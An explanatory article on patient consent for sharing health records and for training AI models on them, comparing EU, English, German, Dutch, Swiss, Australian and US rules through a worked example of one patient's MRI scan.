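# Patient consent for sharing health records and training AI on them: how health systems differ

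## Patient consent and the two uses of health data

A patient consents to the use of her health records when she agrees that a doctor, hospital, researcher or company may share or use them. Consent is one of several grounds on which the law can permit this. Statutes also allow hospitals to share or reuse records without asking, sometimes with a right for the patient to refuse. The rules depend largely on whether a record is used for the patient's own care, which is called primary use, or for anything else, such as medical research, planning services or training an AI model, which is called secondary use.

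The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), separates the two uses in much the same way. Its definition of primary use includes the administrative and reimbursement services that go with care, so an insurer's use of data to pay for an operation still counts as primary. The regulation is in force, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) says it starts to apply on 26 March 2027, with further parts following in 2029, 2031 and 2035, so in late 2026 patients cannot yet exercise the rights it creates.

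### One patient's scan

Clara is an invented patient in an EU country. After months of headaches she goes to a local clinic, which takes an MRI scan of her head. The radiologist sees a shadow, and the clinic refers her to a hospital with a neurosurgery department and sends the scan and the doctor's notes along. The hospital operates. Two years later a company asks the hospital for several thousand head scans with notes, to train a model that detects tumours, and Clara's file is among them. At six points someone might have to ask her, or she might want a say:

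1. The clinic proposes the scan. Staff explain it and ask whether she agrees to have it.
2. The clinic files the images and notes. Staff rarely ask about this, because clinics generally have a legal duty to keep records.
3. The clinic sends the file to the hospital. Depending on the country, the doctor asks her, treats her agreement to the referral as enough, or sends the file unless she has blocked it.
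4. The hospital supplies the file to the company. It may ask her beforehand, offer her a way to refuse, or do neither.
5. The company wants the same file for a different model. Whether anyone must go back to Clara depends on how wide the first permission was.
6. Clara changes her mind. By then the model may be in use in other hospitals.

Secondary use begins when Clara's file is supplied to the company. Whether AI is involved does not determine the category. If the surgeon runs a finished model on Clara's scan to plan her operation, that is primary use, but training the model on the same scan is secondary use. The European Union counts training algorithms for healthcare as a form of scientific research, whether publicly or privately funded.

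### Four different things

When Clara agrees to lie in the scanner, she consents to treatment. That consent makes the examination of her body lawful but does not cover later uses of the images, even if she signs a single form that mentions both.

Doctors also owe their patients a duty of confidentiality, which is much older than data protection law. A patient can release a doctor from this duty. In Germany, for example, a doctor who discloses a patient's secret without authority commits a criminal offence. The release lets the clinic's doctor tell an outsider, but it does not give the outsider legal grounds for whatever it then does with the information. Conversely, in many systems, legal grounds under data protection law do not by themselves release the doctor from the duty.

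Consent can also be a legal basis, meaning a legal ground for using personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits an organisation from using health data unless it has a legal basis under Article 6 and meets one of the conditions for sensitive data in Article 9. Consent is one of several options under each article. A clinic that treats Clara will normally rely on others, such as a legal obligation under Article 6 and the provision of healthcare under Article 9. Consent would hardly work here, because Clara could withdraw it at any time and the clinic would still have to keep her record.

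The rules for research are less settled. Under draft guidelines on scientific research from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, an organisation can ask for explicit consent if no European or national law permits a research use of health data. Many lawyers had read the GDPR as requiring no new legal basis when a hospital reuses its own records for research. The EDPB (2026) is stricter in the factsheet to those guidelines. It presumes that research is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital first collected the data, but the hospital must still have a valid legal basis, such as the public interest or a legitimate interest. Work by a company can also count as research. The law firm Hogan Lovells points to the board's own example of a pharmaceutical company running a clinical trial, which qualifies, and a retailer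 analysing its sales, which does not.

If the hospital relies on the public interest or a legitimate interest, Clara may have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. She must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the hospital can continue if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh them. Research that is necessary for a task in the public interest can also continue over her objection. Objecting is different from withdrawing consent, since she never gave any.

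### Why an opt-out is not presumed consent

Under an opt-in, the data holder (the hospital, practice, insurer or registry that keeps the records) may use Clara's data only if she has agreed beforehand. Under an opt-out, it may use the data unless she has refused. People often describe the opt-out as a kind of consent, reasoning that a patient who could have refused but didn't must have agreed. HIQA's *International review of consent models for the collection, use and sharing* (2020), a background paper from Ireland's health regulator, for example, pairs opt-out with "implied consent".

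The same paper quotes the GDPR's definition of consent, which requires a statement or "a clear affirmative action". A patient who never opened the letter about opting out has done neither, and guessing what silent patients want does not make it lawful to use their records. A scheme that uses those records therefore needs another legal basis, one that would hold even for a patient who has never heard of the scheme. The opt-out is a safeguard on top of that basis, and it may be a good one or a poor one.

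*D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), which is expert guidance without legal force, describes the EHDS opt-out from secondary use as a free-standing right, distinct from both withdrawing consent and objecting under the GDPR. Clara need not give a reason for opting out, and the data holder cannot weigh her refusal against its own interests, which makes the opt-out stronger than an objection. It is weaker than a withdrawal of consent, which would oblige an organisation relying on that consent to stop, because it binds only projects that an authority approves afterwards. A company that already has a permit may go on using her record, and a permit can run for ten years. Under strict conditions, national law may also let public health bodies and others acting for public authorities use the data of people who have opted out,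 so the scheme as a whole does not rest on patients' agreement.

The right to opt out covers only secondary use under the EHDS, a limit that a patient could easily miss. The regulation does not govern access that a hospital and a company arrange by contract. If the company obtained Clara's scan that way, her opt-out would not stop it, and she would have to rely on the GDPR or national law.

### What the company receives

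Before it sends the scan, the hospital will probably replace Clara's name, address and patient number with a code and keep the list that links the code to her. The data are then pseudonymised. Anyone with the list can identify her, so the file remains personal data for the hospital. Data are anonymised when no one can reasonably identify a person from them. Neither the GDPR nor the EHDS opt-out applies to anonymised data, but, as Misek and colleagues note, anonymising data is itself a use of personal data and requires a legal basis.

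Clara's file would be hard to anonymise. Schwarz and colleagues ran face-recognition software on head MRI scans without names, and its first choice was the right person's photograph in 83% of cases. Detailed notes can also identify a patient, because an unusual combination of dates and diagnoses may fit only one person.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) include an example close to Clara's, in which a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The excerpts do not directly identify anyone, the hospital will never get them back, and the institute decides what to do with them. Whether they are personal data for the institute then depends on the institute's own means of identifying people, so the same file can be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute.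 If a contractor analysed the file on the hospital's instructions instead, the hospital's ability to identify Clara would make it personal data for both of them.

The board proposes testing a dataset by whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something about them from it. If none of these is possible, the data are anonymous. Otherwise, they need further analysis. The guidelines are a draft, and the board took comments on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They build on *EDPS v SRB*, a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. That judgment also limits what a hospital can gain from the argument, because the court held that an organisation collecting data directly from people must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone.

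The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. White reported on 22 October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that member states had agreed to keep the present definition. The European Parliament had not settled its position by then, so the narrower definition remains a proposal.

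"De-identified data" is a United States term for records whose identifiers have been removed by a method that federal health privacy law accepts, such as deleting the items on a fixed list. The European test for anonymous data has no fixed list, so a file that passes in the United States may still be personal data in Europe. A contract that uses "de-identified" and "anonymous" interchangeably is likely to be wrong about one of them.

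### What makes consent valid, and why AI training strains it

Consent under the GDPR must be informed, specific and freely given, and the patient must be able to withdraw it at any time. Training an AI model makes each condition harder to meet.

Clara could not give specific consent to the company's project when the clinic scanned her, because the project did not yet exist. The usual remedy is broad consent, one agreement that covers future research not yet specified, and the EDPB accepts it within limits. The law firm summary Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research* explains that the draft does not allow an organisation to keep data for "scientific research" in general. The organisation must name an area of research and show how it intends to use the data there. Research on brain tumours would presumably qualify, but a general medical model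 that learns from everything a hospital holds, including head scans, is much harder to fit into an area. Other remedies give the patient more to decide. Granular consent offers separate choices by type of data, purpose or recipient. Time-limited consent lapses on a set date unless she renews it. Dynamic consent lets her follow how her data is used and change her choices through an online account.

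The hospital can inform Clara only about what it knows. It can tell her that a company will train a model on her scan, but it may be unable to say who will buy the model, which later products the company will build on it, or whether another firm will take the company over.

Whether a patient agrees freely depends largely on the consent form. If a form about data is in the stack of papers she signs on the morning of brain surgery, she may well believe that the operation depends on her signature. In some services, the patient can't benefit unless her data is used. For example, an app that screens photographs of skin cannot work without the photograph. But a hospital can remove a patient's tumour without giving anyone her scan to train AI, so it has no good reason to tie the two together. It can ask about training on a separate form, on another day.

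Withdrawal is the condition of consent that is hardest to apply to training. The company can delete Clara's scan from its files, but the scan has already changed the model's parameters, and the model may retain some of its training data. There is no simple way to remove one patient's contribution from the model. If a consent form offers withdrawal "at any time" without explaining this, the company is promising more than it can deliver.

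### The dispute

These rules reflect a disagreement about what patients and health systems owe each other. On one view, patients have a right to control their medical records. To get well, Clara told her doctor things she would tell nobody else. On this view, using that information for another purpose without asking her treats her as a source of material, which is wrong even if nobody ever identifies her and no harm follows. A practical argument for asking is that patients who do not trust the system with their secrets may stop telling them to their doctors.

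The other view emphasizes that Clara's treatment depended on other people. Her surgeons knew what to do because earlier patients' records had shown what worked, and in a shared health system other people's contributions paid for the operation. On this view, someone who accepts these benefits but withholds her own record, when its use would burden her very little, leaves it to others to contribute theirs. Supporters also argue that the record is not hers alone, since radiologists, nurses and laboratory staff wrote most of it. They add that refusals can leave gaps in the data that make a model worse for some groups of patients.

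The rights argument is strongest where a stranger could recognise the patient or use the data against her. It is weaker where the data stay in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which users cannot take records away. The argument from reciprocity depends on the system being shared, so it is strong for a public cancer registry and much weaker for a company that will sell the finished model back to the hospital. Even where this argument succeeds in showing that Clara ought to contribute, using her records without asking her requires further justification.

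The European Union combines both positions. Its regulation makes secondary use the default because datasets should be as complete as possible, and gives every patient an opt-out to protect autonomy. Only public bodies and those who work for them may override a refusal, and these are roughly the cases where the argument from reciprocity is strongest. Under the regulation's preamble, research on the data is also expected to yield products at "affordable and fair prices", but a preamble does not bind a company to any price.

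### Questions for a designer

Anyone designing a consent arrangement has to answer the following questions in order, because an early answer can change or remove a later question.

1. Is the use primary or secondary? If a project does both, each part needs its own answer.
2. For each organisation that will hold the data, are they personal, or truly anonymous?
3. Which legal basis permits the use, and does a doctor's duty of secrecy require a separate release?
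4. If the basis is consent, can the arrangement meet all four conditions for the model in question? If it is something else, does the patient get an opt-out, a right to object, or no individual choice?
5. How finely can she choose, and for how long does her choice last?
6. How will she hear of the choice, and who checks for a refusal before any data leave the hospital?
7. What will happen to the data, and to a model already trained on them, if she changes her mind?
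8. What protects the patients who never made a choice at all?

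## Sharing records between doctors and hospitals

When the clinic refers Clara to the neurosurgery department, the surgeon can get her records in two ways. The clinic's doctor can choose what to send and who receives it, or the surgeon can search a network that lets authorised staff open what other clinics and hospitals hold about her. Sending the records raises few problems of consent, since Clara has just heard why the surgeon needs her head scan. Her agreement to the referral is a weaker justification for a search, because a surgeon looking for the scan may also find the notes of a psychiatrist she saw ten years ago, which nobody decided to send.

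### Three designs

In some systems, doctors share records without asking the patient. Anyone treating Clara can open her record. Professional duty and the software limit this access, and the software can restrict what each kind of staff sees and log every access. If Clara wants part of her record withheld, she has to persuade a doctor. Emergencies need no special rule, because the emergency department already has access.

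Other systems share Clara's record by default but give her a right to refuse. Her refusal may stop the system from creating a shared record at all, which leaves an emergency doctor with no shared record to consult. It may instead keep the record but close it to some or all doctors. The law can then allow an override in an emergency, often called "breaking the glass". Or it may hide a single document, and someone then has to decide whether doctors can see that a document is missing. If they can, Clara may have to explain herself at every appointment. Otherwise, they may prescribe from a medication list without knowing it is incomplete.

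A third group of systems shares records only after the patient agrees. The network shows nothing about Clara until she consents to sharing with all providers or with named ones. India's consent-based exchange belongs to this group. If nobody has asked Clara for consent and she arrives unconscious, the hospital's search finds nothing, just as if she had refused. An override is of little use unless her doctors had already connected her record to the network, which the law may forbid without her agreement.

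### England's single patient record

Doctors in England mostly share records without asking the patient, treating acceptance of care as implied consent to pass on the information that care requires. Section 251B of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 also requires providers to share information that will help with a patient's care, unless the patient objects or would be likely to object.

What a doctor can see depends on where the patient lives. Each general practice is the data controller for its own records, which makes it legally responsible for them, and its partners decide what to share (Ali, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, 2026). Regional shared care records link some providers. A national Summary Care Record holds key facts such as medications and allergies, often for use in urgent care. Patients can opt out of it (Hill Dickinson, *The Single Patient Record*, 2026). According to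 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, GP Connect also already gives NHS organisations providing direct care access to the GP record (*GPs have ‘real concerns’ over Single Patient Record*, 2026).

The Health Bill, which the government introduced on 14 May 2026, would replace much of this local discretion with a national duty. It would let the Health Secretary make regulations creating a single patient record for everyone in England. According to the government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), the regulations could specify who must share data with the record, who can see it and how to enforce the rules. Providers that do not comply could face fines. Citing the bill's explanatory notes, Leiu writes in *Health Bill*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the duty could extend to private providers and even IT suppliers, and that professionals treating private patients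 could also use the record.

The government plans to link existing record systems rather than build one enormous database. The Health Secretary told Parliament that the record "preserves the data where it is", as quoted by Hill Dickinson. A doctor would see everything in one view, while the GP's notes stayed in the GP's system. The equality impact assessment, also titled *Health Bill* (2026), lists the intended contents as medical history from birth, diagnoses, imaging and laboratory results, prescriptions and care plans, with adult social care to be added later.

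According to the *Health Bill* fact sheet, clinicians should have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients by March 2027, through links between the existing regional systems. From 2028, all patients should be able to see a core set of their own data in the NHS App. Fuller records are planned first for maternity and frailty, then for other areas including cancer and mental health. The goal is to cover the whole population and the full range of data by 2030.

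#### The power to set aside confidentiality

The most disputed provision, the proposed section 250E(3), would allow regulations to provide that processing information in line with them "does not breach any obligation of confidence". Ministers want it because practices may withhold data if they fear a claim for breach of confidence.

The National Data Guardian, the statutory adviser on patient confidentiality, asked the Commons committee to remove the new power. Her argument appears in evidence from Eden Openly, a clinical health-education platform that supports the record but wants firmer safeguards. She argued that implied consent and the existing duty to share already allow doctors to pass on what a patient's care needs. She also argued that the power would go further than getting data into the record, because it could lift the duty of confidence from anything done with the data afterwards.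 She proposed lifting the duty only for the act of supplying information, so that ordinary confidentiality law would still govern who opens the record and why. MPs approved the clause in committee without voting on her amendment.

Her version would meet the government's stated concern. A GP could not be sued for supplying data that the law required, and a receptionist who opened a neighbour's file would still be breaching confidence. It is harder to see what the wider power adds, unless ministers expect uses of the record that confidentiality law would otherwise block.

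#### What a patient could refuse

Patients in England do not yet know whether they will be able to opt out of the single patient record. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing for MPs from an independent initiative and two charity bodies, reported in May that ministers had not decided whether patients could opt out for direct care. When an MP asked on 2 July whether a patient could share only part of her record, the minister replied that the details would come in regulations, but promised that clinicians would be able to redact information too sensitive to share. Eden Openly objects that this gives the choice to the clinician. A fifteen-year-old's privacy, for example, would then depend on whether the clinician noticed that her father could read the record.

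The campaign group medConfidential wants the statute itself to include an opt-out, and predicts in *Second Reading of the Health Bill* that officials will otherwise weaken it. The BMA has been reminding worried patients of the National Data Opt-Out, but that covers research and planning and does not stop other doctors from seeing a patient's record.

#### Objections and the government's reply

GPs have their own professional interests to protect as well as their patients' interests. They would have to supply data and might remain liable for what happened to it. Pulse's *GP leaders warn Health Bill gives ministers sweeping powers over patient data* quotes a King's Fund fellow's warning that the bill does not settle who the data controller would be. The same article reports medConfidential's fear that hospitals and others will write into what used to be the practice's own notes. Digital Health's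 *GPs and hospitals to share patient data for single patient record* reports that the BMA also wants patients to have a full log in the NHS App of who has opened their records and why.

Phil Koczan, a GP who advises NHS England, replied in Pulse that only staff directly involved in a patient's care would see the information they need, and that the system would record every access. The government says the bill creates no new legal route for using records for research or planning. Critics point to another clause, also printed by Pulse, which would let the Health Secretary disclose personal information from "an information system" to facilitate research. The Lords could usefully settle how far that clause would apply to the single patient record.

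Koczan's reply rebuts the charge that every GP record will go into one database, but it answers the complaint about guarantees less fully. Role-based access and audit logs are planned, but the bill itself only requires the Health Secretary to consider the need for adequate safeguards. Both Houses must approve the regulations after a consultation, but they can ordinarily only accept or reject them whole, so a member who disliked one access rule would have to vote against the entire record to oppose it.

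Public support for a single record comes with conditions. In the government's deliberative survey of 2,000 people, over three-quarters were in favour and fewer than 10% were opposed, according to the *Health Bill* impact assessment. Participants in the wider exercise also asked for a log of access and limits on which staff could see what.

The bill is not yet law, and no provider is under the new duty until it passes and both Houses approve regulations. It had its second reading in the Commons on 1 June and finished committee stage on 16 July (UK Parliament, *Health Bill*, 2026). Its Commons report stage and third reading were set for 7 and 8 September, according to the title of the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). The Lords were due to take it up on 13 October (Collis, *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, 2026), and the Health Foundation's *Briefing*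 (2026) for the Lords committee stage followed on 26 October. On 1 December, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) was still calling for patient rights and open standards to be added to the text.

### The European Union's right to hide

The EHDS regulation settles the question that England has put off, and does so for all member states. Article 8 gives patients the right to restrict doctors' and hospitals' access to all or part of their electronic health data. Patients must be told when they do this that it may affect their care. Doctors will not be able to see that a patient has restricted anything.

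Article 11 allows a doctor to open restricted data in an emergency when this is necessary to protect the vital interests of the patient or someone else. Article 9 gives patients a right to find out who has opened their data, including in an emergency. Clara could therefore hide her psychiatric notes from the surgeon, and if an emergency doctor opened them while she was unconscious, she could find out afterwards.

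Hiding the restriction protects patients from pressure, because a visible lock would show the surgeon that Clara had something to hide, and he might ask about it. But without a visible lock, he may not think to ask about a drug that matters for the anaesthetic. Eden Openly makes a similar point about distrust in England, that an incomplete record that looks complete is more dangerous than one with an obvious gap. Doctors could reduce the risk by assuming that any record may have gaps and asking every patient about medicines, as careful doctors already do.

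Under Article 10, a member state may also let patients opt out of the exchange altogether, so that doctors cannot reach their data through the access services the regulation creates. A state that offers this opt-out must make it reversible, and may decide whether doctors can override it in an emergency. A patient who moves between two EU countries could therefore lose the right to opt out, or find that emergency doctors can override the opt-out in one country but not in the other.

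These rights apply to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions from 26 March 2029, and to medical images (including Clara's scan), laboratory results and discharge reports from 26 March 2031. Until those dates, national law applies.

### Four national records

**Germany** changed from opt-in to opt-out. Since January 2025 the public health insurers have created an electronic patient record for every insured person who has not objected, and since October 2025 doctors and hospitals have had to use it. A practice gains access when it reads the patient's insurance card. Access lasts 90 days by default, or three days for a pharmacy. The patient doesn't enter a PIN, so a hospital can open an unconscious patient's record if it has her card.

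A German patient can refuse the record entirely, block a particular practice from seeing it, or hide a document from all practices at once. She cannot hide a document from just one practice, so if she wants her neurologist but not her dentist to read a psychiatrist's letter, she must block the dentist from the whole record. By law, doctors must point out the patient's right to object before they add data on sensitive matters such as sexually transmitted infections, mental illness or abortion, and they may add genetic test results only with her explicit consent.

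Since the Senate of **the Netherlands** rejected a national patient record in 2011, the law has let providers make records available through an electronic exchange system only with the patient's explicit consent. The rule applies to records that other providers can look up. A GP can still send a referral letter to a surgeon without this consent, because a doctor may inform others directly involved in the treatment. Patients can give their consent to individual providers or record their choices in an online service called Mitz.

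The Dutch system shows the problem with emergencies most clearly. If a patient has never registered a choice, her GP has not made her summary available, so the emergency doctor has to phone the practice, which may be closed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government made a temporary exception that let emergency departments consult GP data for patients who had registered no choice, but not for those who had refused. This distinction is sensible, and it requires a system that records refusals separately from unregistered choices.

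**Switzerland** gives patients detailed control over their electronic patient record, but few have set one up. Under a federal law in force since 2017, patients must actively agree to have a record. They then decide which health professionals can access it and classify each document as normal, restricted or secret. In an emergency, doctors can see the normal documents unless the patient has changed that setting, and the system notifies the patient afterwards. In November 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, proposed replacing this record with an electronic health dossier that would open automatically for every resident who did not object. The new system would not start before about 2030.

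**Australia** has had an opt-out model since early 2019. Provider organisations involved in a patient's care can open her My Health Record unless she restricts them. She can set an access code for the whole record, limit access to particular documents, remove documents, or cancel the record and have it deleted. If there is a serious threat to life, health or safety and getting her consent is impracticable, a provider can override her access codes for up to five days. The override does not restore documents she has removed.

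Each override appears in the patient's access history, but this helps only if someone checks it. In 2019, the Australian National Audit Office found that the system's operator could not be sure every emergency access had been proper. Parliament moved further towards automatic sharing in 2025, with a law that lets the government require providers to upload certain information, starting with pathology and imaging results, unless the patient asks them not to.

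### The United States

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law, allows a provider to share a patient's record with another provider for treatment without her written authorization. The rule's usual requirement to disclose only the minimum necessary does not apply to these disclosures. A patient can ask her doctor to withhold information, but the doctor generally does not have to agree.

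Since 2021 a second set of rules has also encouraged sharing. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bars providers, exchange networks and makers of certified record software from "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information. Developers and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and providers can lose some Medicare payments. Exceptions let a provider withhold data when another law requires consent that the patient has not given, or when the patient asked the provider not to share and the provider agreed.

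Some records have stronger protection. Federal rules known as Part 2 generally require a patient's written consent before a federally assisted addiction-treatment programme can disclose her records, except in medical emergencies. A revision with a compliance date of 16 February 2026 lets her sign once for all future treatment, payment and healthcare operations, instead of giving narrower consents. States can add stricter rules. California, for example, has required companies that store medical records electronically to be able to separate information on abortion, contraception and gender-affirming care from the rest, and to limit its flow to other states.

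These laws are hard to apply on a national network, where a single search can return a patient's whole history. The software has to identify which entries came from an addiction clinic, and it can miss related information elsewhere in the record. For example, a medication list that includes methadone may reveal what the withheld clinic notes were about.

Most national searches for patient records go through two overlapping systems. Carequality is a private framework that connects existing networks, and the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which began operating in December 2023, is its government-backed counterpart. A member searching for a record states its purpose. If the purpose is treatment, the other members are expected to respond, and they usually do so within seconds, without a person checking the request.

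In January 2026 Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, and several healthcare providers sued Health Gorilla, which connects other businesses to these networks, and a number of businesses that had requested records. The plaintiffs in *Epic v. Health Gorilla*, filed in a federal court in California, allege that some of these businesses posed as care providers and obtained nearly 300,000 patients' records by claiming to treat them. They also allege that the records were valuable to lawyers recruiting clients for mass lawsuits, and that some defendants returned worthless entries to the networks to look like real clinics. Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing.

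Whatever the court decides, the case exposes a weakness in sharing records without asking patients, who would have had little chance of noticing the misuse. Nobody asked their permission, and the list of disclosures that patients can request under HIPAA leaves out those made for treatment. Someone who falsely claims to be treating a patient can therefore get her records without asking her and without appearing on the list. Networks can vet members and audit unusual searches. They could also show each patient who has looked her up, as Australia does and the EHDS will require, since she knows better than an auditor whether a distant clinic has treated her.

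### Measured benefits and harms

Missing information is common in ordinary care. In *Missing Clinical Information During Primary Care Visits*, Smith, Araya-Guerra and colleagues (2005) asked 253 clinicians in 32 American clinics about 1,614 visits. The clinicians reported that important information was missing in 13.6% of the visits, most often laboratory results, and thought that 44% of these gaps were at least somewhat likely to harm the patient. The study is old and relies on the clinicians' judgement. A recent British review of 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the following year also found communication problems. According to the *Health Bill* fact sheet, fragmented care and poor communication between providers were a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of the women a shared record would have saved.

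One of the better-known studies of duplicate tests looked at headache, Clara's complaint. *Does Health Information Exchange Reduce Unnecessary Neuroimaging and Improve Quality of Headache Care in the Emergency Department?* (Bailey, Wan and colleagues, 2013) covered 2,102 repeat emergency visits for headache in Memphis, Tennessee. When staff consulted the regional exchange, the odds of a brain scan were 62% lower, but total costs did not change significantly.

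This design can mislead because staff chose when to consult the exchange. They may have done so for patients who seemed less ill, or whom they already suspected of having had a recent scan. The same worry applies to *The Financial Impact of Health Information Exchange on Emergency Department Care* (Frisse, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), which studied 12 emergency departments in the same region. In most of the departments, the odds of admission to hospital were 73% lower when someone opened the exchange record. Information alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Staff opened the exchange in only 6.8% of visits, which suggests that laws making records available will achieve little if doctors have no time to read them.

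*Outcomes From Health Information Exchange* (Hersh, Totten and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 34 studies and found low-quality evidence that exchange reduces duplicate laboratory tests and imaging, emergency costs and admissions. It found no studies that properly measured harms. A randomised trial by Boockvar, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Effect of Health Information Exchange on Recognition of Medication Discrepancies Is Interrupted When Data Charges Are Introduced*, tested whether exchange data helped hospital staff spot differences between the drugs a patient was taking and those on the hospital's list. It did, until the exchange began to charge for its data. Spotting these discrepancies can help prevent injuries from medication errors, though many discrepancies would never have hurt anyone.

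The main harm to weigh against these benefits is that some patients withhold information from their doctors. Agaku, Adisa and colleagues (2014), in *Concern About Security and Privacy*, analysed a national survey of American adults and found that 12.3% had at some time withheld information from a healthcare provider because of privacy or security concerns. Campos-Castillo and Anthony (2015), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Electronic Health Records*, found that patients whose doctors used electronic records were more likely to have withheld information, after adjusting for other differences, including how patients rated their care. Both results come from surveys at a single point in time, so they cannot prove that electronic records caused patients to withhold anything. Some patients avoid care altogether. In evidence to MPs, the National AIDS Trust said that one in fourteen people with HIV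 say that stigma has kept them away from care. Eden Openly cites this figure but notes that it does not measure the effect of the proposed record.

These studies compare care with and without access to shared records, or record what patients say they fear, but none compares the three designs. The evidence supports having a shared record available, though more weakly than its promoters suggest, and gives no reason to think the benefit depends on preventing patients from hiding part of their record. Whether a right to hide information would bring the silent patients back is also untested. It seems more likely to help than an all-or-nothing right to refuse, because a patient could hide one secret and still have the rest of her record available in an emergency.

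### The systems compared

| System | Default for sharing in care | What the patient can refuse or hide | Emergency | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, present law | Share on implied consent | Can object to sharing; can opt out of the Summary Care Record | Law permits sharing | In force |
| England, single patient record | Providers must share | Undecided; clinicians could redact sensitive items | Details left to regulations | Bill in the House of Lords |
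| European Union, EHDS | Access through national services | All or part, invisibly; full opt-out if the state offers it | Override of hidden data; states decide for full opt-outs | Rights apply from 2029 and 2031 |
| Germany | Record created unless the patient objects | Whole record, a named practice, or a document for all practices | Insurance card opens an existing record without a PIN | In force |
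| Netherlands | Look-up only after explicit consent; direct referral without it | Nothing is available for look-up until she agrees | Doctor may have to telephone the practice | In force |
| Switzerland | Record opened only on agreement | Access by professional; three levels of confidentiality | Normal documents open by default; patient notified | In force; government proposed an opt-out model in 2025 |
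| Australia | Record created unless the patient opts out | Whole record, access by code, or single documents | Override for up to five days; removed documents stay hidden | In force |
| United States | Share for treatment without authorization | Can ask, but the provider need not agree; addiction records generally need consent | Law permits sharing, including addiction records | In force; some states are stricter |

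## Obtaining data for AI training in the European Union

A hypothetical company in Dublin wants 200,000 chest X-rays, with the radiologists' reports, to train a model that flags possible lung tumours. A public hospital in Lyon holds half of them, and a private non-profit hospital in Eindhoven holds the rest. In late 2026 the company can get them only under the GDPR and the national laws of France and the Netherlands, so it has to negotiate with each hospital separately and may well get different answers. From 26 March 2029 it will also be able to apply for a permit under the EHDS, and the hospitals will have to supply any of the images the permit covers.

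### Two legal grounds, and then national law

Supplying the images and training on them are separate uses of personal data, so the hospitals and the company each need their own legal grounds. The company will probably claim a legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR. It must show that the interest is real and lawful, that it needs these data to pursue that interest, and that the patients' interests do not outweigh it. The Lyon hospital cannot make the same claim because it is a public authority, and the GDPR bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks. It needs a law giving it a public task that covers the disclosure. The Eindhoven hospital, as a private body, may be able to use either ground.

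Article 9 is harder to satisfy because its exceptions to the ban on using health data don't include legitimate interest. Unless the company obtains each patient's explicit consent, it will normally rely on Article 9(2)(j), which covers scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law that is proportionate and protects patients. The company must therefore find a statute that allows its kind of research on the kind of records it wants to use.

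Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add further conditions for processing health, genetic and biometric data. Some have added a consent requirement, which is the main reason the same project can need consent in one country but not in another.

French law does not generally require consent for research on existing records. A company can start once it declares that its project follows MR-004, a standard procedure for such studies published by the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The project must serve the public interest. Patients must receive information about it, and the hospital must leave out anyone who objects. A project that departs from the procedure needs the CNIL's authorisation.

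The Dutch Civil Code forbids care providers to give others information about a patient without the patient's consent, but Article 7:458 makes an exception for research in the field of public health. A provider can use the exception if it cannot reasonably ask for consent, or if the nature of the research makes asking unreasonable and the provider supplies the data in a form that makes patients hard to trace. The research must also serve the public interest and be impossible without the data, and the patient must not have objected.

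This could mean that the Eindhoven hospital has to treat old and new X-rays differently. It has a fair argument that it cannot track down everyone it X-rayed in 2012, but the argument is much weaker for future patients, whom it could ask when they arrive. Its lawyers may also doubt that a commercial product counts as research in the public interest, in which case the company would need consent for the whole collection.

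Many of the people in a lung tumour dataset will have died. The GDPR does not cover data about the dead, but medical secrecy does in both countries, so the hospitals cannot use those files without restriction. The company and the hospitals must also assess the risks to patients before they begin, because large-scale use of health data requires a data protection impact assessment.

### *EDPS v SRB* and the coded X-ray

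If the hospitals replace names with codes and keep the key, the company might hope that the GDPR does not apply to it. The leading judgment on this is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice delivered on 4 September 2025.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) traces the case to the 2017 resolution of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could trace back to a person. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, upheld the complaints, but the lower court annulled that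 decision.

The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment. It accepted that coded data may be personal for the sender but not for the recipient, which Chiara (2025) calls a relative approach in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. However, it judged the duty to inform people from the position of the organisation that collected the data, at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

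The judgment concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. Applied to the X-rays, the judgment helps the company much more than the hospitals. The company may fall outside the GDPR, while the hospitals still need legal grounds and must still tell patients who will receive the images. Hospitals could not have named the company to patients X-rayed in 2012, because it did not exist yet, so they would have to inform those patients again before putting their images to the new use.

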